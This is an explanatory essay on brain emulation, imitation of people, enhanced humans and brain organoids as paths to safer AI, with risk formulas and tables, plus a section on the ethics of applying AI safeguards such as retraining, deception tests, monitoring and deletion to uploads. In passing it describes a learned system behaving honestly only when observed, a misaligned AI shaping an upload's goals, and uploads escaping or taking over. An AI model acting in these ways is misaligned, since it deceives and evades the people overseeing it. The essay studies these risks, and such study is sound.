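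Longer tests would not necessarily reveal this. The laboratory could run her for a year of her own time in four days, but it could not compare her with how the engineer would have changed over that year, because scanning destroyed the engineer's brain. Technicians could check that she stayed within the ordinary human range, or try the method on mice and compare them with their littermates. Eth is optimistic about such screening, because psychology and psychiatry can help people recognise antisocial tendencies in an upload, and because brains tolerate small errors. That optimism is reasonable for faults that also occur in people, but a trained part could fail in a way no psychiatrist has seen.

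The error might still be mild. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, yet most people who take these drugs remain recognisably themselves. A substitute close to the real rules might likewise produce a somewhat different person who was no more dangerous. But the substitute replaces part of a human system rather than adjusting a working one, as a drug does, so we can't use experience with drugs to predict how far the emulation would drift.

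A laboratory could keep the model from drifting by leaving out slow learning and restarting it every minute. But the model would then forget every conversation, and might be no more useful than a chatbot.

### AI that imitates people

Language models are partly human in origin because they learn from human writing. They have to learn to continue text by dishonest people as well as good ones, so a model that writes like a kind person may not be kind. Developers then train the model further to be helpful or to complete tasks, which can change its behaviour in ways that don't come from human writing.

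Imitating one person more closely might preserve more of her motives. A 2025 alignment proposal outlines four steps for doing this as a slow form of uploading.

1. Researchers record a volunteer's actions along with detailed signals from her brain and body.
2. They train a new network to predict what she will do next. They start from nothing, because a large existing model might turn into an agent much more intelligent than she is.
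3. They give the network older and older brain signals, so that it can't simply read off a decision she has already made and has to learn how she decides.
4. They run the finished imitation faster than the volunteer, so that it can work on her behalf.

The reasoning starts from ordinary uploading. If someone scanned the engineer and ran a faster copy, the copy would probably care at least a little about the original, so a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. The proposal also includes a bolder conjecture, that close alignment may require something like an emulation of the person, because her values depend on so much of her mind that a machine could not fully serve them without one. Parents seem to be a counterexample, since they care for their children without emulating them. In the proposal's account, parents rely on detailed mental models of their children and also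 shape what the children want.

The brain signals are there because predicting a person can be harder than simulating her. A network that could simulate the volunteer perfectly but had no access to her thoughts could predict her next choice by running the simulation many times and keeping only the runs that matched what she had done so far. If she had made 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no choices, only about one run in a million would match. Training the network to predict well would push it toward shortcuts, and it might become a more capable reasoner than the volunteer, with plans of its own. Brain signals would reveal much of what the volunteer was thinking, so a plain simulation might predict her well enough.

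The plan has several weaknesses, and its supporters acknowledge some of them. The network has to model only the volunteer. But if her next action depends on an email that is about to arrive, predicting what she does favors modeling the sender too, and eventually much of the world. Researchers would therefore have to control her surroundings carefully. Networks also often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and an imitation running at many times human speed would be in such a situation from the start. Supporters answer that methods for dealing with unfamiliar situations are improving.

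One critic objects that the plan assumes a person's real values are whatever she would settle on after thinking for long enough. There might instead be facts about the right way to turn vague and conflicting feelings into consistent preferences. An emulation of an ordinary person might never discover those facts, so a different kind of mind might serve her better. The reply is that only some emulations need to succeed, and that the urgent task is to prevent extinction. The critic also fears what people might do with the resources of a whole galaxy. Carefully selecting the first few people to emulate would help, but a small group chosen for skill in philosophy would not represent humanity, and everyone else would have to trust its members to share their power.

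A more practical obstacle is that the imitation would probably achieve less with the same computers than an AI trained in the usual way, so competitors would overtake it unless governments held them back.

### What imitation reveals about goals

The same behaviour can come from different goals. Suppose researchers record 500 occasions on which the engineer could have forged a safety certificate but refused. A network could match the record by learning never to forge a certificate, or by learning never to forge one when somebody might find out. If one occasion in 1,000 offers no chance of detection, there is a 61 percent chance that the 500 include no such occasion, in which case the record would fit both rules.

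Collecting more examples would not fully solve this, because they would all come from times when the engineer knew that the instruments were on. None would cover the situation of an imitation that later found itself completely unobserved.

The engineer's colleagues can't be sure of her motives either. But they have the same kind of brain as she does, which gives them some reason to think her honesty works much like theirs. The builders of an imitation can't rely on that, because they still need to find out whether it works the way a person does.

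Brain recordings would help a little. If the engineer refused only after estimating her chance of getting caught, that estimate might show up in the recordings, and the network would have to account for it. But a network can predict the signs of a motive without having the motive. Imitation still seems a better starting point than rewarding the network for finished bridges, since a forger could earn that reward as easily as an honest engineer. Imitation gives some reason to expect decent behaviour in familiar situations, but much less reason to expect it from a mind that has gained power over everyone else.

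### Brain cells in a dish

Brain tissue grown in a laboratory can be made entirely of human cells and still not have any person's values. In 2021, the neurosurgeons Alex Ksendzovsky and Jon Pomeraniec, founders of the startup The Biological Computing Co., were feeding stock market data to living brain cells in a dish. *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million betting brain cells can (someday) outcompute* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes their hope that such cells will eventually outperform silicon.

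The human cells come with no memories or upbringing, so what the tissue learned, such as how to predict share prices, would depend on the signals used to train it. If it ever became capable enough to have goals, its human cells would give little assurance that those goals were humane.

For now, there is no evidence that such tissue could gain an advantage over humanity. As with a living brain, nobody can speed it up or copy what it has learned. If a company connected the tissue to a conventional AI, the danger would come mainly from the AI. A more immediate worry is that a large enough piece of tissue might be able to suffer.

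### Joined minds

Two people whose brains exchanged signals directly might begin to think as one. In 2012, Sotala and Harri Valpola described a way to do this by connecting the two people's exocortices, implants that would serve as extra cortex. They assumed that the cortex uses variations of one basic method everywhere, so engineers would not need to imitate hundreds of different ones. They also assumed that scientists already understand that method fairly well, and that the cortex can move functions from one area to another, so functions would gradually move to the implant.

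The connection would need to carry an enormous amount of information. The two halves of a single brain share about 100 million connections. In the 2010s, the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme that aimed to record from a million electrodes and stimulate up to 100,000 neurons. Even if it had fully succeeded, it would have provided only a hundredth as many connections for recording as the two halves of a brain share, and a thousandth as many for stimulation.

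People joined in this way would keep their human motives and still think at the speed of neurons. The danger is that they might stop checking one another. If a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If all 100 have merged into a mind with one conscience, the chance of a report might be 1 percent. This is speculative, since nobody has merged two people's minds, and a joined mind might keep its members' disagreements.

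A reader suggested that if an exocortex gradually replaced a failing brain, technicians could copy the person to other hardware without a detailed scan. Eth replied that engineers would still have to understand in great detail how the brain processes information. Otherwise, the result might be intelligent but behave very differently from the person, and would be better described as brain-like AI.

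The parts of the brain outside the cortex would also need replacing. If compassion depends on them, an engineer whose implant preserved only the cortex's functions could keep her knowledge of bridges but lose her concern for the people who cross them. Unlike a scanned person, she would be alive during the change and could report that something felt wrong, unless the implant had already replaced the parts of her brain she needed to notice it.

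## Would it be safer to have uploads or enhanced humans before advanced AI?

Advanced AI would probably be safer if uploads or enhanced humans came first, because they could do more to solve alignment than present researchers can. But trying to create them first could still be a mistake. Brain emulation research might help AI developers long before it produced an upload, and children selected for intelligence take decades to grow up. AI is advancing so much faster than either alternative that both plans now seem to need a long halt to AI development.

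### Four years into four thousand

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that passing through a world of uploads would probably improve our chances of a good outcome. She thinks the world can't stay as it is and expects it to end in one of four lasting conditions: human extinction, totalitarian rule, an intelligence explosion that people control, or one that they don't. A world of uploads would be another temporary stage before one of these.

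One reason to think uploads would be safer is that they would start with familiar human motives, so a government could prepare many safety measures years before the first scan. For example, the uploaded bridge engineer's employer would know in advance that she gets lonely and resents being lied to.

Uploads might also ease an arms race. When two projects compete to build AI, each is tempted to save time by neglecting safety. Salamon's example of a lead in such a race is the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If a project with a four-year lead got uploads first and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, each upload would have 4,000 subjective years to work. The project could spend 3,600 of those years designing safety measures for the AI and still have 400 left to build it.

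Faster computers would be less of a threat to uploads than to living researchers. Salamon repeats Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Living researchers fall behind as hardware improves because the AI programs they study get faster while their own thinking does not. If hardware doubled in speed, an upload would also think twice as fast, so the programs would seem to her to run at the same speed as before.

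Waiting for experiments would slow the uploads down, though. If training an experimental AI takes a month, the uploads could run only 48 such experiments one after another in four calendar years. They could make enormous progress on the parts of alignment that resemble mathematics, but much less on the parts that require building systems and observing what they do.

The speed may also be unrealistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed. A detailed emulation has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second of the upload's life. At human speed, the computer has 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each update, including the time its processors spend exchanging signals. The post assumes a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a type of chip that AI companies use, and calculates that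 updating the neurons alone would take about 11 microseconds. That fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times human speed, but not the 10 available at ten times.

On these figures, a four-year lead would give each upload 20 years of thought. Each would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, and 1 percent of the AI chips that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* projects for the end of 2027 would support about 50 uploads. Together they would do 1,000 person-years of work in four years, as much as 250 living researchers. According to a note to readers, the post's ideas are the author's own, but an AI model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations. Chips designed for emulation might also perform much better. The estimate is still a good reason not to assume that the first uploads would have a thousandfold speedup.

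Salamon warns that a world of uploads would not be stable. If living researchers can design advanced AI, uploaded ones can design it sooner, so such a world must either build AI or find a lasting way to stop the research. A single family of copies might also take over, and competition might eliminate the human values that made uploads attractive. A rival could also shorten the leader's head start. If the rival got equally fast uploads six months after the leader, the head start would be 500 subjective years instead of 4,000, and the leader's uploads would know that a competitor was now working as fast as they were.

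### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that AI would probably arrive more safely in a world that already had uploads. But he objects that humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI. If AI came first and went well, a friendly superintelligence could help us manage uploads. Bostrom thinks the upload route is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about ordinary people's ability to handle AI.

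A comparison of the two routes also has to include Bostrom's worry that emulation research might produce brain-like AI instead. Let q be the chance of this, and N the chance that the brain-like AI causes an existential catastrophe. If uploads do come first, let W be the chance that they cause a catastrophe, and A′ the chance that AI causes one later, provided the world has survived the uploads. Then:

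total risk = q·N + (1 − q)·[W + (1 − W)·A′]

W and A′ can't simply be added, because AI can destroy the world only if uploads have not already done so. The formula therefore multiplies A′ by (1 − W).

Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose that building AI directly carries a risk of 30 percent and brain-like AI a risk of 40 percent. Uploads carry a risk of 10 percent, but if they arrive safely, they reduce the later risk from AI to 10 percent. The part in square brackets is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19 percent, and the total risk is 19 percent plus 21 percent of q. The upload route is therefore safer than building AI directly only if q, the chance that the research produces brain-like AI first, is below about 52 percent.

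The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Throughout the table, the risk from uploads is 10 percent, brain-like AI is a third more dangerous than AI built directly, and uploads cut the later risk from AI by two-thirds.

| Risk from building AI directly | Risk from brain-like AI | Risk from AI after uploads | Uploads first is safer if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
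| 30% | 40% | 10% | 0.52 |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 0.62 |

Someone who puts the direct risk at 15 percent should want uploads first only if the research would almost certainly not lead to brain-like AI, which agrees with Bostrom's remark about pessimism. The result also depends heavily on how much uploads would help. If they reduced the later risk from 30 percent to 20 percent instead of 10, the limit in the middle row would fall from 0.52 to about 0.17. Nobody knows any of these probabilities, but people who disagree about uploads can use the formula to see what they need to argue about. Most of the recent debate concerns q.

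Salamon is least sure about this part of her case. She thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck for emulation, so donors could help by funding more of it. But better neuroscience, better scans and faster hardware would also speed up brain-like AI, and she leaves open whether emulation or AI would gain more.

### A plan to upload people before 2040

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad, has proposed a way to produce uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. The hope is that people could upload existing alignment researchers and run them faster, instead of slowing AI down or finding more productive ways to study alignment. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a 2023 discussion of the plan between him, Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and the organiser.

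The main method is expansion microscopy. Technicians infuse a preserved brain with a gel that swells it to 11 times its size in each direction, which makes its synapses visible under a light microscope. They also attach fluorescent labels to proteins in the membranes of its neurons, because these proteins determine how a neuron responds to a signal, and two synapses of the same shape may contain different ones. Davidad expects dozens of kinds of these proteins to matter, and puts the chance that they will be a serious obstacle at about 70 percent.

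He would test the method on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, build a model from the scan, and see whether the model reproduced the recorded activity. One drawback is that an organoid has no behavior to test, whereas with a worm, researchers could check whether the copy remembered where the original had found food. Sandberg worries that researchers might keep adjusting a bad model until it fits the data and never learn what they left out.

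During the discussion, Davidad estimated the cost of imaging an expanded human brain, which would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope images about 10^-14 cubic metres per second, so finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-rays from a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, could do the job for about $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein. This method would work only if the size and shape of a synapse turned out to reveal which proteins it contained.

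Imaging may have become a smaller problem since then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of expansion microscopy at perhaps $4 billion, if engineers can combine today's fastest microscopes and best way of preparing tissue.

Even a good scan might not produce a useful researcher. The participants did not settle whether the upload would resemble the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery. It would if the model left out slow learning, and an alignment researcher who kept forgetting recent work would gain little from running faster. The participants also left open whether the plan would help brain-like AI, though they noted that AI might arrive too soon for this to matter.

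### Who would use the partial results?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, thinks that emulation research is harmful until it fully succeeds. His recent argument has four steps.

1. An upload has to get many different things right, including the brain's wiring, its chemistry, its innate drives and the slow changes by which it learns.
2. Some of these are much easier than others, so researchers will be able to run parts of a brain on a computer long before they can run a person.
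3. The parts that make a brain good at learning are useful without the rest. AI developers could enlarge them, train them and combine them with other methods.
4. Research that gets between about 5 and 95 percent of the way to an upload therefore makes dangerous AI more likely, and most projects that make progress will stop somewhere in that range.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a true upload would be risky but probably worth the risk, because it might be able to protect humanity from AI. Suppose, though, that a project that stops partway raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while one that succeeds lowers it by 10. The project is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than one in 11. Few people who know the history of brain emulation would give a new project odds that good.

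He considers several ways to avoid the problem. A laboratory could work in secret until it had a complete upload, but the work would take many people many years, and he doubts it would stay secret. The laboratory could try to copy a brain without learning how it works, but its scientists would need to test models of small pieces first, and tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. The laboratory could also leave out slow learning, which may be the most valuable part for AI developers, but he thinks the emulation would then be only about as useful as a present-day language model.

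One critic of the argument answers that researchers would start with flies and mice, and that a mouse emulation would not take over the world however long it ran. They could compare the emulation with real mice to tell whether they were making progress, which is much harder in AI alignment. Benson-Tilsen worries that someone else, such as a company, could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other AI.

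The same critic points out that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without learning from brains. The companies can also read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks, so a brain scan might teach them just as little. Benson-Tilsen replies that uploads can rescue us from AI only if they can do something AI can't yet do, and that someone will work out how to put that ability into a computer before the first upload is complete. AI developers can then use that discovery.

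The reply is strong against the hope that uploads will outthink AI, but weaker if uploads are meant to provide researchers whom people can trust. An upload of an honest engineer might be valuable even if AI systems already matched all her abilities, and in that case the research would give AI developers little new.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to measure the harm, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of progress in AI, and that $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2 percent of a year. The 3 percent comes partly from a list of important advances, which includes some that came from biology, such as the idea of a neural network, and others that did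 not, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Benson-Tilsen can accept that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience. He thinks this is because neuroscience has had little to offer them so far, and that a project that came close to an upload would change that. The two estimates also concern efforts of very different sizes. A grant of $100 million would make a small difference to a large field, and the average harm from such a grant may well be tiny. A project with a real chance of producing an upload would cost billions and would have to discover how brains learn, which is the knowledge that worries him. A donor could reasonably see the small grant as nearly harmless, though also unlikely to produce an upload, and still oppose the large project.

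### Mapping a brain without copying it

Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience can contribute to AI safety, agrees that a project aimed at human uploads would do harm by default. He makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which he would like to see much more of.

His exception depends on the difference between the cortex's learning method and the small groups of neurons that supply innate drives. AI developers would most like to understand the learning method, but Byrnes doubts that a map of the whole brain would tell them much more about it, because scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, including detailed studies of small pieces. A map also records the brain at a single moment, so it might in principle reveal what an animal knows, but it wouldn't show how the animal works out something new.

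But scientists understand few of the groups behind the drives, and a map could show which are worth studying first. If scientists learned how the brain produces concern for others, the makers of a brain-like AI might be able to give it something similar. Byrnes adds that nobody needs this knowledge to build a powerful AI, so companies are unlikely to discover it on their own. He therefore thinks this research helps safety far more than it helps AI developers.

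Benson-Tilsen gives this some credence but is not persuaded. He argues that a map that helped lead to a working upload would also have helped produce dangerous partial results along the way. He also distrusts the form of the argument, because AI safety researchers have often claimed that their work would speed AI up slightly and make it much safer, and he thinks the results have been bad. He compares choosing such projects to buying a used car, where a buyer who can't tell which cars are good should go elsewhere, even though there may be a good one on the lot.

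Byrnes answers that the same reasoning would rule out almost all published work on alignment, and that people should judge each proposal by its details. He thinks that speeding up AI should count heavily against a proposal but not automatically rule it out. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about how long advanced AI can be delayed. Benson-Tilsen thinks that treaties, professional norms and public disapproval could postpone it considerably, so he doesn't want to lose any of that time. Byrnes doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research for long, so he wants to solve as much of alignment as possible before advanced AI arrives.

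### Enhanced people as alignment researchers

Enhancement might avoid the problem of partial results. A laboratory that used genetics to make people more intelligent would not have to put any of the brain's abilities into a computer. Benson-Tilsen supports research on enhancement for this reason. He would even accept some extra knowledge of how brains work if it led to implants that made people more intelligent, though he doesn't see how implants would.

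In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed that governments stop the development of more powerful AI worldwide while scientists make some people much more intelligent. Those people would then work out how to build a superintelligence safely. The proposal assumes that today's researchers are unlikely to solve alignment however long they work on it.

Byrnes objects that more intelligent people would be better at AI research as well as safety research. Suppose that, at the present rate, researchers need 20 more years to build a superintelligence and 60 more to learn how to align one. If enhanced researchers made both kinds of work three times as fast, the superintelligence would arrive in less than seven years and the alignment solution in 20, which would still be too late. The solution would come first only if the enhanced researchers didn't work on AI development, or if a halt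 stopped everyone from working on it.

Enhancement may not speed up both kinds of work equally, though. Developers can improve an AI by trial and error, since most failed experiments waste only time and money. People might get only one chance to align a superintelligence, so they would need to foresee serious mistakes before making them. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that greater intelligence is especially valuable for problems like this. If enhancement made alignment research ten times as fast and AI research only three times as fast, alignment in the example would take six years and finish slightly before AI research. No one has measured either number, and enhanced researchers who were eager to see what they could build might make advanced AI arrive first.

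Byrnes also points out that enhanced people would not be superintelligent. They would still need time for experiments and would benefit from long projects that others had already begun, such as a map of the brain. If enhancement failed or AI arrived first, people would have only the alignment research that already existed. He therefore wants to continue that research now, even if enhancement looks promising.

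### What AI progress leaves of these plans

By 2026 the main difficulty was that uploads seemed likely to arrive after advanced AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls emulating a human brain within our lifetime "a monumental task". The post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a guess by Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, that the first human emulation might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons thinks the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The post adds that he seems to mean a generic brain that can't learn, so an upload of a particular person would take longer. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

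The formula for total risk assumes that either uploads or brain-like AI will come first, but AI developed in the ordinary way may well arrive before both. If q is 0.3 and the other numbers stay as they were, trying for uploads first would lower the total risk from 30 percent to about 25 percent. But if ordinary AI has a 95 percent chance of arriving before the research leads to anything, the reduction shrinks from almost 5 percentage points to about a quarter of a point.

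Uploads could instead come soon after human-level AI, with its help. Salamon also mentions that a limited AI could help make uploads, which would then design a more advanced AI. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, some of the work would still take months however intelligent the AI was. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and chemistry limits how fast technicians can prepare brain tissue.

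| Step | Time needed, even with very advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

These steps mostly have to happen one after another. By the post's estimate, the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and could easily take more than a year. Meanwhile, AI companies would have systems that were cheaper than uploads and easier to improve, so without a halt they would have little reason to wait.

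The post also questions whether the wait would be worthwhile. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane", and people might understand an AI's inner workings better than an upload's. Making an upload much more intelligent would be a far larger change than giving her a drug, and harder to check. The post gives a 10 percent chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10 percent chance that governments could agree on a halt. It then guesses how much the uploads would help and how much sooner they would arrive, and concludes that spending $100 million now would lower the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million. Someone who trusts human motives more could reach a figure many times higher, but uploads would look like a promising plan only if every one of these guesses were far too low.

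### How long would a halt have to last?

Each plan needs AI development to stop for a different length of time. The table shows how likely a halt is to last long enough for each plan if its chance of collapsing is the same every year, taking 2026 as the starting point for the two longer plans.

| Plan | Years needed | If 1% collapse each year | If 5% collapse each year | If 10% collapse each year |
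|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads made with the help of human-level AI | about 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Uploads made without it, on Schons's guess | about 22 | 80% | 32% | 10% |
| Researchers selected as embryos | about 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |

The last row also assumes that the first selected children are intelligent enough to make a difference. Current selection methods add only a few IQ points, so scientists would have to develop much stronger ones, which would add years to the wait.

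The first plan looks far easier, but its halt would have to begin when a halt would be hardest to maintain. Companies and governments would already have AI that could do almost any kind of work, and each would gain enormously by resuming first. The chance of collapse in that year may be much higher than 10 percent. People would also have to trust the AI that helped make the uploads. If it were badly aligned and were filling gaps in the engineer's scan, it could give her goals that suited its own.

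None of these plans seems able to work without a halt to AI development, unless AI progress slows by itself. Mapping the brain's wiring comes closest, because the results would be useful even if no one ever made an upload. But Byrnes expects a basic map of a human brain in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short, and scientists might then need years to use it.

A decades-long halt would also have to deal with brain research. Suppose a treaty limited the training of large AI models but let laboratories keep emulating mice. If Benson-Tilsen is right, those laboratories might discover a learning algorithm that ran on ordinary computers, and the treaty's limits would no longer prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The treaty might therefore have to restrict the research that was supposed to produce uploads during the halt. Byrnes doubts that governments would go so far. He notes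 that basic research that might make uranium cheaper to enrich is still legal everywhere, and that researchers looking for new kinds of AI often sincerely believe their work makes AI safer.

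## Could safeguards meant for AI be used on minds that were once people?

Nearly all safeguards meant for AI would work on an upload, but some would be terrible to use on one. The bridge engineer's upload would be software, so her operators could pause, read, rewrite or delete her, as developers do with an AI. If she has feelings and interests like the living engineer's, rewriting her would be brainwashing and deleting her would be killing. The last claim in the AI risk argument, that people may be unable to correct a dangerous mind in time, therefore depends on which corrections are morally acceptable as well as which are possible. Limits on speed, copying and control of armed forces raise fewer objections, because people would probably accept such limits on themselves if they had an upload's abilities.

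### The same treatment for an upload and an enhanced person

Developers usually correct an AI by training it further. They test it in artificial situations, some of which look real, and monitor what happens inside it. They also restrict which tools and networks it can use, copy it freely, and withdraw versions that misbehave.

| What developers do to an AI | Done to an upload | Done to an enhanced person |
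|---|---|---|
| Retrain it | changes her values, perhaps without her agreement | would take forced drugs, surgery or new implant software |
| Test it in artificial situations | deceives her about her whole world | possible as a police sting |
| Monitor its inner workings | reads her thoughts | impossible, except for what passes through an implant |
| Restrict its access | confines her, possibly for centuries of her own time | house arrest, or a ban from certain work |
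| Copy it | creates another person with her memories | impossible |
| Restore an earlier version | erases everything she has lived through since | impossible |
| Shut it down | suspends her if someone keeps her saved state, and otherwise kills her | kills her |

Correcting a genetically enhanced person would be up to the police and courts, because almost everything in the last column is impossible or would need legal authority. The engineer's colleague with the implant would be easier to correct, since the manufacturer could change his software overnight. But if the implant did part of his thinking, an update he hadn't agreed to would be more like forced surgery than a phone update. Switching the implant off might impair him as a brain injury would.

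Pausing an upload is gentler than detaining a living person in any way. Suppose the police suspect an upload who runs at 100 times human speed, and a judge needs two weeks to hear the case. If she keeps running, she has almost four years of subjective time to hide the evidence or escape. If the police pause her, she loses none of her own time, though her husband spends two weeks without her. They could also slow her to human speed and let her talk to her lawyer. Being able to pause or slow her would make her easier to correct in time than an enhanced person, provided no copies of her were running elsewhere.

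The same controls would give whoever owned the hardware power over the engineer. An operator able to pause her for a judge could also do it to win an argument. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, expects conscious emulations to be vulnerable and finds that other writers have given this less attention. Gizmodo suggested that the law might treat a human emulation as a non-person, with no protection against destructive editing.

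### Emma's treatment

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the usual ways of making an AI safe could easily do serious wrong to any system whose interests matter for its own sake. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until someone shows how to align them without mistreating them. They don't recommend leaving powerful systems unaligned or claim that an ethical method is impossible.

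Their main example is Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds around 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to work even as well as a dreaming or psychotic person's, and about a million more to think coherently. The company then tricks her into believing that she has escaped, and watches whether she copies herself or tries to exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

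Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company probably wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys earlier versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. To justify itself, the company would also have to show that it had not overlooked any other wrongs, including harms no human can imagine.

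Parts of Emma's story don't fit the engineer's upload well, because Emma was never a particular person. An accurate copy of the engineer could think from the start and would not need millions of years of adjustment. But deceiving her would take more elaborate lies than deceiving Emma, because she remembers the outside world. A test of whether she would forge a safety certificate when nobody was watching works only if she believes that nobody is watching, and convincing her might take a false office, false colleagues and a false husband.

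Rewriting an upload's values would also be harder to defend than choosing values for a new mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether programmers may design new minds to support the rights of existing humans. One argument in favour is that programmers have to give a new mind some values, so they might as well choose good ones. An upload already has values, and her operators could leave them alone. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft that dives joyfully into the sun because its designers gave it that wish. Even if building Sun Probe wrongs nobody, it would be wrong to take a woman who loves her husband and rewrite her values so that she wants to dive into the sun.

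The company might call its deletions self-defence. Bradley and Saad answer that the company knowingly created the danger, and that many of the versions it deleted were too confused to threaten anyone. Saving backups would not fully solve the problem either, because someone would have to make sure they were never destroyed.

### Consent and quarantine

The best reply to Bradley and Saad appeals both to consent given before the scan and to the reasons governments give for quarantine. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could validly consent, because the company has to shape her mind before she can agree to anything, it has to deceive her about much of what follows, and she changes so much that an old agreement may no longer express her wishes. But the engineer could consent with a lawyer beside her before anyone had altered her mind. She could accept certain kinds of deception without knowing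 when they would happen, much as patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo.

Governments also confine innocent people who carry a deadly disease, if the danger is serious and nothing milder would work. An upload whose values nobody has checked, and who can do a century of thinking in a year, might be a comparable danger. If a government had no part in creating her, nobody could object that it had caused the danger itself. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation even to misaligned AIs for restricting them to protect the public. Developers could save the AIs' states and compensate them once the danger had passed. Bostrom and Shulman think it might be reasonable to spend around 0.1 percent of the cost of running an AI on storing its states.

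This reply can probably justify a period of confinement and supervised testing, with an independent judge reviewing the case, but it can't justify everything in the table. Doctors may isolate a patient with a deadly infection, but they may not alter her character so that she stops minding, or kill her because isolation is expensive. Volunteers in medical research can usually leave when they like, but the upload has no living body to return to. The laboratory and the engineer would need to agree beforehand on what would happen if she withdrew, such as a pause or a life under lighter restrictions.

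Copying makes consent less reliable. A thousand copies would all remember signing the agreement, but the one the operators plan to delete tonight may feel that she hadn't understood it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. These copies would need protection even if each one sincerely consented.

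Two other defences are weaker. A company might claim that a less scrupulous rival will create emulations if it doesn't. Bradley and Saad reply that every company that acts on this reasoning adds to the race it fears. A company might also promise later copies wonderful lives to make up for what earlier ones suffered, but the later copies would be different people, so their good lives wouldn't make up for that suffering.

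### How the case differs for near-term AI

Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to Antony, an imaginary AI system from 2030. Antony matches or exceeds people on virtually all mental tasks and keeps learning from experience. He also has a global workspace, a central hub that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. Roughly speaking, such broadcasting is enough for consciousness according to one leading scientific theory. If Antony has interests, his developers would wrong him by deceiving, confining or deleting him, just as Emma's company wronged her.

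It is less clear whether Antony has any interests, because he wasn't modelled on a conscious brain. But if he can suffer, his suffering may be harder to recognise. We can guess that the engineer would be hurt by losing her husband, but we don't know what would hurt Antony. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a more human-like mind is more likely to have interests, while a less human-like one is more likely to suffer harms that we can't detect.

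Bradley and Saad point out that people may also find it easier to judge emulations fairly, because useful ones are not imminent and nobody yet has a motive to discount their interests. AI companies, by contrast, already depend on training methods that Bostrom and Shulman say would be extremely unethical if used on humans. The subjects give no informed consent, cannot leave and are often replaced. Companies would therefore have to change a great deal if some future system had interests, though the comparison doesn't prove that present systems do.

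### Would a computer copy have any claim on us?

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. On this principle, a researcher who would give a living mouse a painkiller before an operation should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said it is better to assume that emulated people have feelings and deserve rights, even if we have doubts.

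Sandberg also pointed out that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. Researchers would have a duty to care for them and might have no right to switch them off. He was unsure whether researchers could store a damaged emulation while trying to make a better one. Because scanning would probably destroy the original brain, he compared making an upload to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

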